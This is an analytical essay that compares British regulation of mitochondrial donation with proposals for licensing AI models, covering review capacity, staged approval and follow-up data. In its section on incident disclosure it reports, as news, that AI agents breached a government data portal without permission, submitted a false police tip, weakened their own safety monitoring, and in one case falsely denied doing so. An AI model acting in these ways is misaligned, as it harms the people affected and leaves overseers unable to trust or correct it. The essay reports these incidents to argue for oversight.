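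Targets like those for embryologists would also work for the people who test AI models. An unskilled tester may miss a dangerous ability, making a model look safer than it is. Before accepting a team's results, a regulator could give the team a model with 20 hidden faults and count how many it found. Like the HFEA, the regulator would have to set the pass mark and the number of trials, and it should require enough trials that a weak team could not pass by luck.

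### Licensing each model

A regulator could review every frontier model, because there are few of them. Suppose it had 100 reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year, and developers submitted 50 models a year. Each model could then receive 3,200 hours of review. That is a realistic amount of time for a serious examination, since the attacks on Fable's safeguards before its release took thousands of hours in total.

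Finding 100 people with the right skills might be harder than paying them. The HFEA's board worried about the supply of geneticists even for a treatment that few women would need, and AI developers compete for the same specialists a regulator would want. The reviewers would also have to work in parallel, because a model might be out of date if they took as long to review it as the Statutory Approvals Committee usually takes to decide one patient's case.

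Reviewing the model also can't show whether each use of it is safe. The same model might summarise medical research well but be bad at choosing a patient's drugs.

### Licensing each use in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator could approve one use and reduce supervision as evidence accumulates. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

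In Utah, a physician approves every prescription the AI makes for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. From then on, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The HFEA has never relaxed its supervision of mitochondrial donation in this way, but by July 2025 it had approved only 35 patients, about a third of the number in Utah's first stage.

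The stages limit early harm, but 500 patients are too few to rule out rare errors. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 cases without one, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but for a drug that could kill a patient, a regulator would need many more reviewed cases before it let the AI prescribe alone.

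Sampling is also a slow way to find problems. Suppose the AI treated 1,000 patients a week and made a serious prescribing error in 1 per cent of cases, and a physician checked 20 random cases each week. The chance of seeing at least one error would be 18 per cent in the first week and 87 per cent after ten weeks. By then about 100 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Checking more of the unusual cases would help if the physician could identify them.

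Utah's approach works best for a narrow use with clear results. A regulator could keep a list of approved high-risk uses, much as the HFEA lists conditions for embryo testing, and remove any entry that proved too broad. "Medical advice" would be a poor entry because it covers both explaining a blood test and choosing chemotherapy. No list could cover everything people might ask a general chatbot, so the regulator would have to focus on uses where a mistake could cause serious harm and a company was responsible for the result.

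### Licensing each customer

The closest AI parallel to approving each patient is vetting the people who may use a dangerous model. Developers already did this in 2026 for models with strong hacking ability. Anthropic vetted users of Mythos, and OpenAI vetted users of the GPT-5.6 preview and of GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities.

The Statutory Approvals Committee's questions suggest a fair way to choose such customers. An applicant for a hacking model could have to show that it had systems to defend, that a weaker model would not do the job and that it could keep the access secure. If the only question were whether the applicant worked in computer security, almost everyone who applied would pass, as with the "particular risk" test. The question about a weaker model would rule out more applicants, as the question about embryo testing does with patients.

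The regulator should also publish its questions and give reasons for a refusal. This would answer much of Adam Conner's objection to the American system. A committee with published tests could still make bad decisions, but a rejected applicant could challenge its reasons. The regulator could withhold details that would identify a customer, as the HFEA does with patients, or reveal weaknesses in its defences.

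An approval is harder to enforce for software than for a fertility treatment. A clinic can check that eggs came from the named woman, but an approved security company may have a dishonest employee, or a criminal may steal a password. In June 2026 Anthropic could not reliably check even its users' nationality in real time. Vetted access therefore needs identity checks at each login, records of what customers do and a way to cut them off quickly.

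Conditions T124 and T125 keep mitochondrial donation inside a licensed clinic. A similar condition could stop a customer from passing access to a subcontractor or moving the model to another company's computers. None of this would work for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot choose who downloads it.

### Where individual review stops being possible

The number of cases a regulator can decide depends on its staff and the time each case takes:

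cases per year = reviewers × working hours per year ÷ hours per case

With 100 reviewers working 1,600 hours each, the regulator has 160,000 hours a year. The times in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the limit changes.

| Type of review | Time per case | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full file with expert advice | 20 hours | 8,000 |
| Check on an organisation's need and security | 8 hours | 20,000 |
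| Short check on a person's identity and purpose | 10 minutes | 960,000 |
| Quick look | 1 minute | 9.6 million |

A regulator of this size could vet every company in a preview like GPT-5.6's, as well as thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies, but it could not vet every member of the public who uses AI. AI systems had 700 million weekly users by February 2026. Even one minute a year for each user, which is too short to learn much about anyone, would take about 7,300 full-time reviewers.

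Reviewing individual requests is even less feasible. If each of those users made ten requests a week, there would be 364 billion a year, and spending one minute on each would occupy about 3.8 million reviewers. Careful human review therefore becomes impossible between tens of thousands of organisations and millions of individual users, and a larger budget would raise the limit only slightly.

Beyond that point, software has to do the checking, as Anthropic's classifier already does for Fable. Even a classifier that blocked 99 per cent of attacks would let through 10,000 of every million. A regulator could not check every decision the classifier made, but it could test the classifier before the model's release, set a maximum error rate and have people review a random sample of its decisions every week.

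## The children born, and what follow-up can reveal

The expert panel had argued that some risk would remain until doctors tried mitochondrial donation in people. On 16 July 2025, eight years after Newcastle received its licence, its team published the first results in two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven women had given birth to eight children, and an eighth woman was pregnant. All the children were healthy at birth, but three had more of their mothers' mutant mitochondrial DNA than the team had expected.

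### What the two papers report

Hyslop and colleagues covered the laboratory work and the pregnancies, while McFarland and colleagues covered the health of the mothers and children. The clinic offered pronuclear transfer only to women for whom embryo testing looked unlikely to work, rather than assigning treatments at random, so the results can't show which treatment would work better for a given woman.

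Of the 39 women who had embryo testing, 16 (41 per cent) became pregnant, and they had 18 children. Of the 22 women whose eggs the clinic fertilised or tried to fertilise for pronuclear transfer, eight (36 per cent) became pregnant. The gap is wider per attempt. After pronuclear transfer, the clinic placed a single embryo in the womb 40 times, and 20 per cent of these attempts led to a confirmed pregnancy. The figure after embryo testing was 39 per cent, although some of those attempts used two embryos.

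In the pronuclear transfer group, more pregnancies failed soon after a positive test. Three of the six women who had an early loss later had a successful pregnancy, two of them with eggs from the same donor as before. Hyslop and colleagues concluded that neither the mother's biology nor a mismatch with the donor's mitochondria readily explained the losses. The procedure itself therefore remains a possible cause.

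### Why the patient counts differ

Reports of the results give 25, 22 or 19 patients because they count different things, as BioNews's breakdown of the stages shows. The HFEA announced that 25 women had "undergone pronuclear transfer", while the manuscript by McFarland and colleagues gives 25 as the number who had started or completed it. The published abstract of *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (2025) gives 22.

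| Stage reached | Women | Share who became pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| HFEA approval | 32 | 25% |
| Egg collection | 25 | 32% |
| Eggs injected with sperm | 22 | 36% |
| Pronuclear transfer | 19 | 42% |
| Embryo placed in the womb or frozen | 18 | 44% |

Three of the 22 women had no normally fertilised eggs, so only 19 had the transfer. The published pregnancy rate of 36 per cent is accurate, but the rate after egg collection, 32 per cent, is more useful to a woman deciding whether to start treatment. Some women were still in treatment, so the rates may rise.

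### Mutation levels in the eight children

The table combines results from both papers. "Not detected" means below about 3 per cent, the limit of the standard test. A more sensitive method detected between 0.06 and 0.17 per cent in three of those five children.

| Disease in the mother's family | Mother's level in urine | Child | Level in blood at birth | Level in urine at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
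| Severe heart muscle disease | 79% | Boy | 16% | 20% |
| Blindness | 98% | Girl | 12% | 13% |
| Fatal heart muscle disease | All mutant | Girl | 5% | 9% |
| Fatal heart muscle disease | All mutant | Boy | Not detected | Not detected |
| Blindness | 89% | Girl | Not detected | Not detected |
| Blindness | 82% | Girl | Not detected | Not detected |
| Blindness | All mutant | Twin boys | Not detected in either | Not tested |

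The highest share of mutant DNA in a newborn's blood was 16 per cent, eight times the 2 per cent that supporters of the treatment had often quoted. The two figures measure different things, because the 2 per cent was carryover in an embryo a few days old, and the share of mutant DNA could change in the nine months before birth.

The level of mutant DNA probably did change. Hyslop and colleagues tested 62 embryos that were unsuitable for treatment and found an average of 1.18 per cent mutant DNA, with a maximum of 3.9 per cent. The embryologists had also scored how much of the mother's cytoplasm they moved in each procedure. The scores for the children with 12 and 16 per cent mutant DNA were low, much like those for children with almost none, so careless transfer is an unlikely explanation. Partial reversion during pregnancy is a better one, but nobody can confirm it because the HFEA's rules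 do not allow clinics to test the embryos they use.

Mary Herbert, who led the laboratory study, said the levels were "higher than we would have expected", according to Scientific American's *Eight Healthy Children Born Using Three-Person IVF Technique*. The children can still be well because even 16 per cent is far below the 80 per cent that Newcastle Hospitals gives as the threshold for illness. Embryo carryover was a poor predictor of the level at birth, but in these eight cases the error was too small to bring any child near that threshold.

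The blood results may understate the levels in other tissues. Joanna Poulton, a mitochondrial geneticist at Oxford, gave an example in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two papers on the use of mitochondrial donation*. A woman with the same mutation as the boy with 16 per cent had symptoms, though her level was only 11 per cent in blood. It was 81 per cent in muscle. The boy's mother shows a similar pattern, with 36 per cent in blood, 79 in urine and 94 in muscle. His own urine level of 20 per cent is therefore more reassuring than his blood result, though nobody has tested his heart or muscle.

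A Greek trial of spindle transfer for infertility suggests that the level can rise much further. Two of the seven children showed reversion. In one, the mother's share of mitochondrial DNA rose from below 1 per cent in the embryo to between 30 and 60 per cent at birth, depending on the tissue. The child was well because the mother's mitochondria were healthy. Heidi Mertes, a medical ethicist at Ghent University, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *First results on babies born with pioneering technology* (2025) that the same rise could be "devastating" in a family with mitochondrial disease.

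Together, the British and Greek results show some reversion in five of 15 children. From these results, Dagan Wells, a reproductive geneticist at Oxford who worked on the Greek trial, estimates that reversion may affect up to a third of embryos. It occurred in 16 per cent of the stem-cell lines that the panel studied in 2016, although those experiments counted only large increases. The cell-line results were early evidence of a real problem, and the panel's decision to call the treatment risk reduction now looks right.

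### How doctors judged the health problems

Five of the eight children had no medical problems. One had a urinary tract infection, which antibiotics cured. Another had brief muscle jerks from the age of seven months, and doctors diagnosed a rare form of infant epilepsy that usually goes away by itself. The jerks stopped without treatment after three months. This child had no detectable mutant DNA at birth.

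The most serious case was a baby with high blood fats, a fatty liver and an abnormal heart rhythm. A low-fat diet resolved the first two problems within three months. Her mother had also had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy. Two independent cardiologists concluded that the abnormal rhythm had enlarged the baby's left heart chamber. Drugs returned the chamber to normal, and doctors were slowly reducing the dose.

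McFarland and colleagues had reasons to doubt that the mother's mutation was responsible. The mutation thickens the heart muscle and is not known to disturb the heart's rhythm before it does so. The baby had little mutant DNA, and genome sequencing found no inherited cause. Ordinary IVF also carries a somewhat higher risk of heart defects, as do some metabolic conditions in the mother.

The procedure is harder to rule out. The Newcastle team argued that any harm from pronuclear transfer would probably affect the children in similar ways. Bert Smeets, a Maastricht geneticist who advises the HFEA on applications, disagreed. Procedures and donors differ slightly, he argued, so one child could suffer a harm that the others escape. Smeets has the better argument, since reversion affected only some of the children.

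Without a fair comparison group, nobody can say whether heart problems are more common after pronuclear transfer. One child born after embryo testing also had a heart defect, following a pregnancy complicated by diabetes, but the clinic does not routinely follow children born after embryo testing. It knows the mutation level of only 10 of those 18 children, and the highest was 7 per cent. In response to the case, the clinic arranged a heart check at three to six months for every child born after mitochondrial donation.

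Good health so far is also weak evidence that the treatment prevented disease. Five of the eight children, two boys and three girls, come from families with Leber hereditary optic neuropathy and are probably still too young to show symptoms of it. Poulton puts the risk at about 20 per cent for boys and 4 per cent for girls, so we would expect only about 0.5 cases among these five even without treatment. The low mutation levels are much better evidence of benefit than the absence of symptoms.

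### What eight births can prove

Suppose that none of the health problems came from the procedure. The eight births then include no case of serious harm, but they provide only seven independent observations, because the identical twins came from one embryo. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the same calculation as for 1,000 clean AI tests gives the highest rate that the results leave open at 95 per cent confidence:

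(1 − *p*)<sup>7</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.35, or 35 per cent.

Seven good outcomes can't exclude a rate of serious harm as high as one in three pregnancies, though the true rate may be far lower. That upper limit depends on how doctors classify one child's heart problem. If the procedure did cause it, one harm in seven would raise the limit to about 52 per cent.

To bring the limit below 5 per cent, the clinic would need 59 pregnancies without serious harm, which would take more than 60 years at its average pace since 2017. Even then, the result would cover only harms that had appeared by the time the children were checked. According to Scientific American, the oldest child was just over two in July 2025 and the youngest under five months. The manuscript by McFarland and colleagues gives the oldest child's age as five, but only two children had reached the 18-month assessment, which fits the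 younger age better.

Few newer results exist. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 19 November 2025* (2025) record that applications for mitochondrial donation rose after the papers came out. In August 2026, *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese report on an investigation by the journal *Nature*, still put the number of Newcastle births at eight.

### A voluntary system with an early end

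The clinic's licence requires it to offer follow-up, but parents can refuse. So far they have cooperated, and all eight children are in the 18-month developmental study. At an event covered in Progress Educational Trust's *Mitochondrial donation does it work what next*, Douglass Turnbull of the Newcastle team described a further review at age five. The clinic has planned no assessments after that age.

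Five years of follow-up is too short to answer some of the most important questions. It ends before Leber disease normally appears, and long before any of the girls has children. Two of the three children with detectable levels of the mutation at birth are girls, who could pass it on. Liu also reports a 2022 study of mice with two types of mitochondrial DNA, which looked healthy at birth but developed heart trouble, high blood pressure and muscle wasting as adults. The results may not apply to people, but a five-year study of children could not detect illness that first appears in adulthood.

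Doctors could also test for reversion before birth. In the Greek trial, tests of embryos and amniotic fluid showed that reversion happened before about the fifteenth week of pregnancy. The panel had counted on prenatal tests as a safeguard, but none of the Newcastle patients chose one, so the safeguard played no part in the first eight births. Their choice is understandable after years of trying for a child.

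The children's levels of mutant DNA can also fall. The girl with 5 per cent in her blood at birth had none detectable at 18 months. A single blood test at birth would miss both a fall like this and a later rise.

### Eight years with little published

For most of this period, the public knew almost nothing about the results. The HFEA confirmed the first births in 2023 only because the Guardian made a freedom of information request. It said there had been fewer than five by April of that year, but would not give details because they "could lead to the identification of a person" to whom it owed confidentiality, according to Science Chronicle (2025).

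Scientists planning their own trials wanted more information. Wells said in Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three ‘Parents’* (2023) that "if there are any negative things to be considered", researchers needed to hear of them soon. Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, pointed out that the public had no information about the children until the papers appeared. Smeets called the delay a key unanswered question. He compared the eight births in seven years with the 150 a year that the Newcastle group had projected if every eligible woman chose the treatment.

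Defenders mainly cite privacy. Liz Curtis, who runs the Lily Foundation, a charity for affected families, called the births "a deeply personal matter" in 2023. David Thorburn, an Australian researcher who campaigned for the treatment there, said the team had to wait until there were enough births to publish without exposing families. Andy Greenfield, who had chaired the British panel, said that the pandemic had slowed the work and that critics underestimated how hard it is to turn research into a clinical service.

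These are good reasons to withhold a child's sex, birth date and exact mutation, but weaker reasons to withhold whether reversion had occurred. The HFEA could have published the highest mutation level in broad bands, or asked independent scientists to examine the figures in confidence and publish their conclusions. A woman considering treatment in 2024 had to rely on what the clinic told her, because no published paper reported whether reversion had occurred in a British child.

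### The HFEA's missing powers

In 2022 the HFEA described the limits of its own authority in a discussion paper on law reform, *The regulation of scientific developments*. The Act does not require clinics to carry out long-term follow-up. It also gives the HFEA few explicit powers over a new treatment process once that process is authorised.

The HFEA's policy is to review most new processes after two years and ask clinics for data. But the Act does not let it set the type or quality of evidence that clinics must send. If the data are poor, the HFEA can extend the review while clinics keep using the process, leaving it "relatively unsighted on the outcomes". It cannot insist that clinics offer a process only as part of research. The Act also does not explicitly provide any option between "authorised for treatment" and "not authorised".

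The HFEA suggested that Parliament could close the gaps in the regulator's powers to demand evidence, or allow a "regulatory sandbox", in which a clinic uses a new process in a limited, closely monitored setting. The HFEA already had something similar for mitochondrial donation, because it approves each patient, but it would have much less control over an ordinary new process.

The HFEA had not published a level of mutant DNA in a newborn that would trigger a review, even for mitochondrial donation. A threshold of 10 per cent, for example, would have required it to consider both of the higher results before approving another patient. It may have done this privately, but a published rule would have let outsiders check.

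### Fast evidence and late disclosure in AI

An AI developer can collect evidence far more quickly than a fertility clinic. A popular model may handle more requests in an hour than Newcastle will treat patients in a century, and the developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The damage in the meantime depends on how often the model fails, how many people use it and how long the developer takes to act:

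expected failures = uses per day × failure rate × days until withdrawal

Suppose people use a model 10 million times a day and it fails dangerously once in a million uses. It would fail about 30 times if the developer withdrew it after three days, and about 900 times if the developer withdrew it after 90.

A delay of ninety days is realistic. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

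Anthropic had a similar problem. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Police marked the tip as spam but called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A reporting deadline helps only if the developer has noticed the problem, so a regulator would also need to set monitoring standards.

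AI agents can interfere with that monitoring. OpenAI described two cases in October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A regulator should therefore require records that the model cannot alter.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach like the one in Australia might not qualify. The law also does not require the developer to tell the organisation whose system its model entered. European data protection law normally gives organisations 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach. An AI licence could require developers to tell both the regulator and the victim within the same 72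 hours, with a fuller report to follow.

Developers also have less reason than Newcastle to withhold data on privacy grounds. Publishing details of four births might identify a family, but a monthly count of incidents among millions of users would identify nobody. A company may need to keep an unrepaired security flaw secret, but that justifies only a short delay in publishing the details.

Some AI harms will still take years to show. A tutoring model could gradually weaken pupils' ability to work alone while its daily error rate stayed low. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same pupils for years and record which version of the model each had used, and the developer might replace the model several times before they finished.

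### Narrowing a permission without ending it

California has used the kind of intermediate power that the HFEA said it lacked. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but a week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

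The state acted on near misses, although Waymo's overall record was good. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company's own analysis. That average did not show how the cars would behave at a freeway closure. The state removed freeways from Waymo's permission, which dealt with the known weakness and kept a service that may be safer than human drivers.

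The restriction also gave Waymo time to make repairs. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one of the two recalls still had no fix at the end of November. A regulator that could only grant full approval or impose a complete ban might have hesitated to act over incidents that hurt nobody.

An AI licence could work similarly if it listed a model's functions separately. After an incident like the Medicare breach, a regulator could suspend an agent's access to outside websites but let people keep using the model to edit documents. Anthropic voluntarily did something close to this in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

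Many AI abilities, though, lack the clear boundaries of a freeway. A developer can disconnect a model from the internet, but can't remove the model's knowledge of how to write malicious code without affecting its other programming work. For such abilities, the regulator might have to limit who can use the model, or suspend it while the developer improves the safeguards.

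## Treatment and AI development outside the licensing system

The HFEA has no powers outside the UK. Before Newcastle treated anyone, doctors elsewhere had used the same techniques, mostly for infertility, which the British exception does not cover. An AI licence would have the same kind of territorial limit, but software crosses borders far more easily than patients do.

### The birth after treatment in Mexico

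The first child conceived by spindle transfer was born in April 2016. His mother carried a mutation for Leigh syndrome, a severe brain disease that often kills in early childhood. She had already had four miscarriages and lost two children to the disease. The review *Three-parent babies* reports that John Zhang's team, based in New York, rebuilt and fertilised five of her eggs. Four grew into blastocysts, but only one had normal chromosomes. The boy born from it had less than 6 per cent mutant mitochondrial DNA.

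In the United States, Zhang would have needed FDA authorisation to try the procedure on a patient. Mexico appealed to him because "there are no rules", as quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *This Rogue Doctor Wants to Charge Women $100,000 For an Illegal Fertility*. But most of the work happened in New York. Zhang's team disclosed in a 2017 journal article that it had carried out the spindle transfer there, frozen the embryo and shipped it to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara, which thawed it and placed it in the womb. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) had already analysed whether the case was legal in Mexico, in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, and had to return to the question once they learned where the work took place.

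The disclosure started an argument about American law. The fertility doctor Norbert Gleicher and colleagues wrote that it "clearly established intent to breach FDA guidelines", while *Response first birth following spindle cell transfer* (2017) countered that they were misinformed about the agency. The FDA (2017) told Zhang in a letter that August that it regulates an embryo made this way as a drug and a biological product, because the laboratory has more than minimally manipulated the cells. The agency added that Zhang had no authorisation to test such a product in people and that his export met none of the exemptions.

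In April 2016, after the embryo had gone to Mexico, Zhang asked the FDA for a meeting about a clinical trial. He promised not to use spindle transfer in the United States again to support work abroad until the FDA authorised a trial. The FDA declined the meeting because Congress had by then barred it from accepting applications for such trials. In a 2017 letter, the FDA complained that Zhang was still advertising the technique as a cure for mitochondrial disease and a solution to age-related infertility. It asked how he would correct the violation but imposed no penalty.

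Zhang's company, Darwin Life, also set up a clinic in Guadalajara to treat older women. He said it had received hundreds of enquiries, according to BioEdge.

### The infertility trials in Ukraine and Greece

Doctors had tried pronuclear transfer for infertility long before the British votes, thinking that a healthy donor egg might supply whatever the patient's own eggs lacked. In 2003 a 30-year-old woman in China became pregnant this way after two IVF cycles in which her embryos had stopped growing at two cells, according to *Cytoplasmic Replacement Therapy for Poor Quality Human Oocytes* (2019), a protocol in the ISRCTN clinical trial registry. Zhang worked on that case too.

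The Nadiya Clinic in Kyiv reported a healthy birth in 2017, to a 34-year-old woman. The clinic charged 12,000 euros. Its director, Valery Zukin, listed patients from Poland, the Netherlands, Denmark, France, Israel, Portugal and Brazil in The Jakarta Post's *Ukraine doctor pioneering three parent babies* (2017). Dieter Egli, whose reversion experiments had led him to urge delay in Britain, told WLRN (2018) that the technique might help in some cases of infertility. Another critic in the same report called the work irresponsible.

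The clinic's trial enrolled 29 women between September 2015 and March 2019 but appeared in the registry only in 2021, according to ISRCTN's *Whole cytoplasmic replacement at zygote stage (day 1 embryo) for the treatment* (2021). A record filed after enrolment ended cannot show which results the researchers originally meant to measure. The clinic planned to follow the children until they were 18 but stopped the trial because of the war, and the registry holds no results.

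The Greek trial is better documented. *First pilot study of maternal spindle transfer* (Costa-Borges, Nikitos and colleagues, 2023) describes the treatment of 25 couples. The women were all under 40, and each couple had been through 3 to 11 failed IVF cycles. The team registered the trial a month before enrolling its first patients, and doctors checked the children periodically until they were one or two.

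| Treatment | Patients | Embryos or transfers | Children | Where the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Guadalajara | 1 woman | 1 transfer | 1 | Journal article |
| Kyiv, general results | Not reported | 21 transfers | 7 | Interview on a commercial website |
| Kyiv, women aged 37 to 47 | 30 women | 3 usable embryos | 1 | Medical conference |
| Greece | 25 couples | 19 transfers | 6 | Journal article |

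The figures for Kyiv's general results come from Egg Donation Friends' *Three-parent baby*, and those for older women come from Genetic Literacy Project. The two groups of patients may overlap.

About a third of transfers led to a child, both in Greece and in Kyiv's general results. Neither clinic had a comparison group, so although this rate sounds promising for couples with so many past failures, some of them might have conceived in another ordinary cycle. Costa-Borges and colleagues wrote that it would be premature to claim the method works for infertility.

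The Kyiv doctors' results for older women were much worse, with one birth from 109 fertilised eggs. Mullin (2019) reported in *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women* that the doctors concluded the technique did not improve the chances of women aged 37 and over.

### Selling the technique to older women

Some clinics continued to sell mitochondrial donation to older women. Edward Chen's July 2026 investigation for *Nature* found a small number offering it to improve the chances of having a baby. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* lists sites in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine, with prices above £5,000 per embryo transfer. The clinics usually argue that younger mitochondria can rejuvenate an older woman's eggs. *Nature* found no high-quality study to support this, and Nuno Costa-Borges,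 who led the Greek trial, warned that his study was small and had no control group.

The advertising has reached Britain. Tracey Sainsbury, a fertility counsellor, told BioNews that more patients were asking her about mitochondrial donation, assuming it was similar to ICSI, a routine form of IVF in which an embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg.

British approval may have helped make the technique look safe. The registry entry for another infertility trial, ISRCTN's *Clinical trial for the treatment of infertility due to poor oocyte quality*, cites the HFEA as finding "no reason to believe" that the procedure is unsafe. But the HFEA's expert panel had supported only cautious use in selected patients, none of whom were infertility patients. An AI regulator should expect its decisions to be used the same way. A developer could advertise a licence for one restricted use as proof that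 the model is safe in general.

### The American bar and the Australian trial

Since December 2015, Congress has attached a rider to the FDA's annual funding that stops the agency from accepting applications for research that intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". The FDA's *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* says that clinical research on mitochondrial donation therefore cannot legally proceed in the United States. The FDA can still act against anyone who breaks the rules, but it cannot assess even a careful proposal with strong evidence.

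Weeks after Congress first passed the rider, a National Academies committee of scientists and ethicists set out how trials could begin in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* (2016). The committee recommended that the FDA consider trials only for women at risk of passing on a disease likely to cause early death or substantial impairment. Researchers would first have to show that the technique was likely to be safe and effective, and only expert centres could take part. The committee also recommended limiting the first trials to male embryos.

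Any unforeseen harm would then end with the boys. The committee had some reason to worry about later generations, since only one animal study had followed the effects into a second generation. It accepted that clinics would have to freeze, discard or donate healthy female embryos, that some women would have no embryo they could use, and that researchers would learn nothing about inheritance from the trials. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics objected that doctors would have to monitor the boys throughout their lives before anyone could conceive a girl, which would make the boys experiments. The objection has some force, but girls born through mitochondrial donation in Britain are also part of an experiment, which may extend to their children.

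The committee did not regard mitochondrial donation in male embryos as heritable modification. On that view, the rider's wording might not have covered a trial using only male embryos, but the FDA's advisory makes no exception for such trials.

Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, argues that the American barriers harm infertile patients and children, because recent studies show that the techniques can help women with poor eggs. The studies show that such women can have children this way, but not that the technique caused the success. A controlled trial would test this, but the rider prevents one in the United States.

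Australia's 2022 legislation, known as Maeve's Law, permits mitochondrial donation only in research and clinical trials for now, which gives the regulator the intermediate option that the HFEA said it lacked. The government set aside up to A$15 million for a trial at one clinic and chose a team led by Monash University in March 2023, according to Kennedys' *Advancement in assisted reproductive technology*. Routine treatment would need a further kind of licence and new state or territory laws, which Page Provan's *Mitochondrial donation* says do not yet exist.

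The team needs separate licences for laboratory training, for further training under trial conditions and for the trial itself. It received the first in November 2025, after more than two years of preparation (Monash University's *The mitoHOPE Program begins pre-clinical research in mitochondrial donation*). Embryologists have since begun practising spindle transfer in a laboratory led by Mary Herbert, who also led Newcastle's laboratory study, and the next application was due for ethics review in August (Monash University's *June 2026 update* (2026)).

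Kennedys expected the trial to start in mid-2026. The Mito Foundation, a patient charity, later expected recruitment in late 2026 and admitted that the process had been "slower than any of us hoped". By August 2026, Monash University estimated that the first participants would join in the second half of 2027, five years after the law passed.

### Whether strict rules drove treatment abroad

The Mexican case only partly supports the claim that bans move risk abroad. The boy born in April 2016 must have been conceived in mid-2015, before Congress passed the rider. The American approval process was still formally open to Zhang then, so the rider cannot be blamed for the first patient's treatment. The rider later closed that process just as he asked to use it, and the Guadalajara clinic for older women followed, so American rules did push some work abroad.

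There is less evidence that Britain's rules had this effect. The Kyiv trial's record lists the study as starting in February 2014, a year before Parliament voted, and the first patient enrolled five weeks before the British regulations took effect. Britain was not among the seven countries Zukin named in 2017. British patients are now asking about the treatment, but nobody has published a count of how many travel for it. Foreign clinics would very probably have gone ahead whatever Parliament decided.

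Defenders of the British system can say that it produced the only substantial published series of births after mitochondrial donation to prevent disease, but it is not the only well-documented programme. The Greek team, whose trial British law would have forbidden, published its results two years before Newcastle did and was the first to report large-scale reversion in a child. The licensed programme learned something important from this work. *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* (Costa-Borges and Wells, 2026) says that recent data still raise questions about whether these methods reliably prevent disease.

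Britain gave suitable patients a legal route to treatment. Once Newcastle had its licence, a woman who carried a Leigh syndrome mutation and had lost two children would have had a strong case before the Statutory Approvals Committee. In the United States, by contrast, even a doctor willing to follow every rule has been unable to apply for approval since December 2015. An AI licensing system should offer a realistic way to get approval, as Britain's system does, or it will mostly restrain the developers who were willing to cooperate.

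### Why a model escapes more easily than a treatment

Even a clinic that ignores the rules can treat only a few people, because it needs egg donors, a laboratory, patients who can travel and an embryologist with a rare skill. The Mexican birth, the seven in Kyiv and the seven that Callaway (2025) counts in Greece total 15 children, although other clinics may have had unreported births.

A single clinic working outside the law can reach only a small share of patients, but a single developer that publishes a dangerous model makes it available to everyone with the right computers. A thief who copies a licensed model's weights can also publish them. A developer can also sell access over the internet from abroad, so customers can stay at home and use a model their own country has refused to license.

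As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest models American companies sell by some months. American companies also have stronger models they have not released, so open-weight models trail the frontier by more than that. A country that refuses a licence for a new closed model may therefore have only months before people can download a similar one.

Those months can still be valuable, but only if somebody uses them to prepare. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April, it helped the affected companies repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. After those months, a licence condition like the HFEA's ban on altering an embryo after the procedure would not constrain the open model, because anyone could retrain it to remove the safeguards.

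### Controlling chips, data centres and hosting

The HFEA controls premises because an embryologist cannot work without a laboratory. The nearest equivalent for AI is the data centre where a developer trains a model. The number of chips needed can be estimated:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

Reaching California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days of training would take about 29,000 chips if each sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a realistic rate for a leading chip from 2023. With cooling, the chips would need roughly 40 megawatts of power. A developer would struggle to hide a site of that size, so a government could require its owner to report large training runs and admit inspectors.

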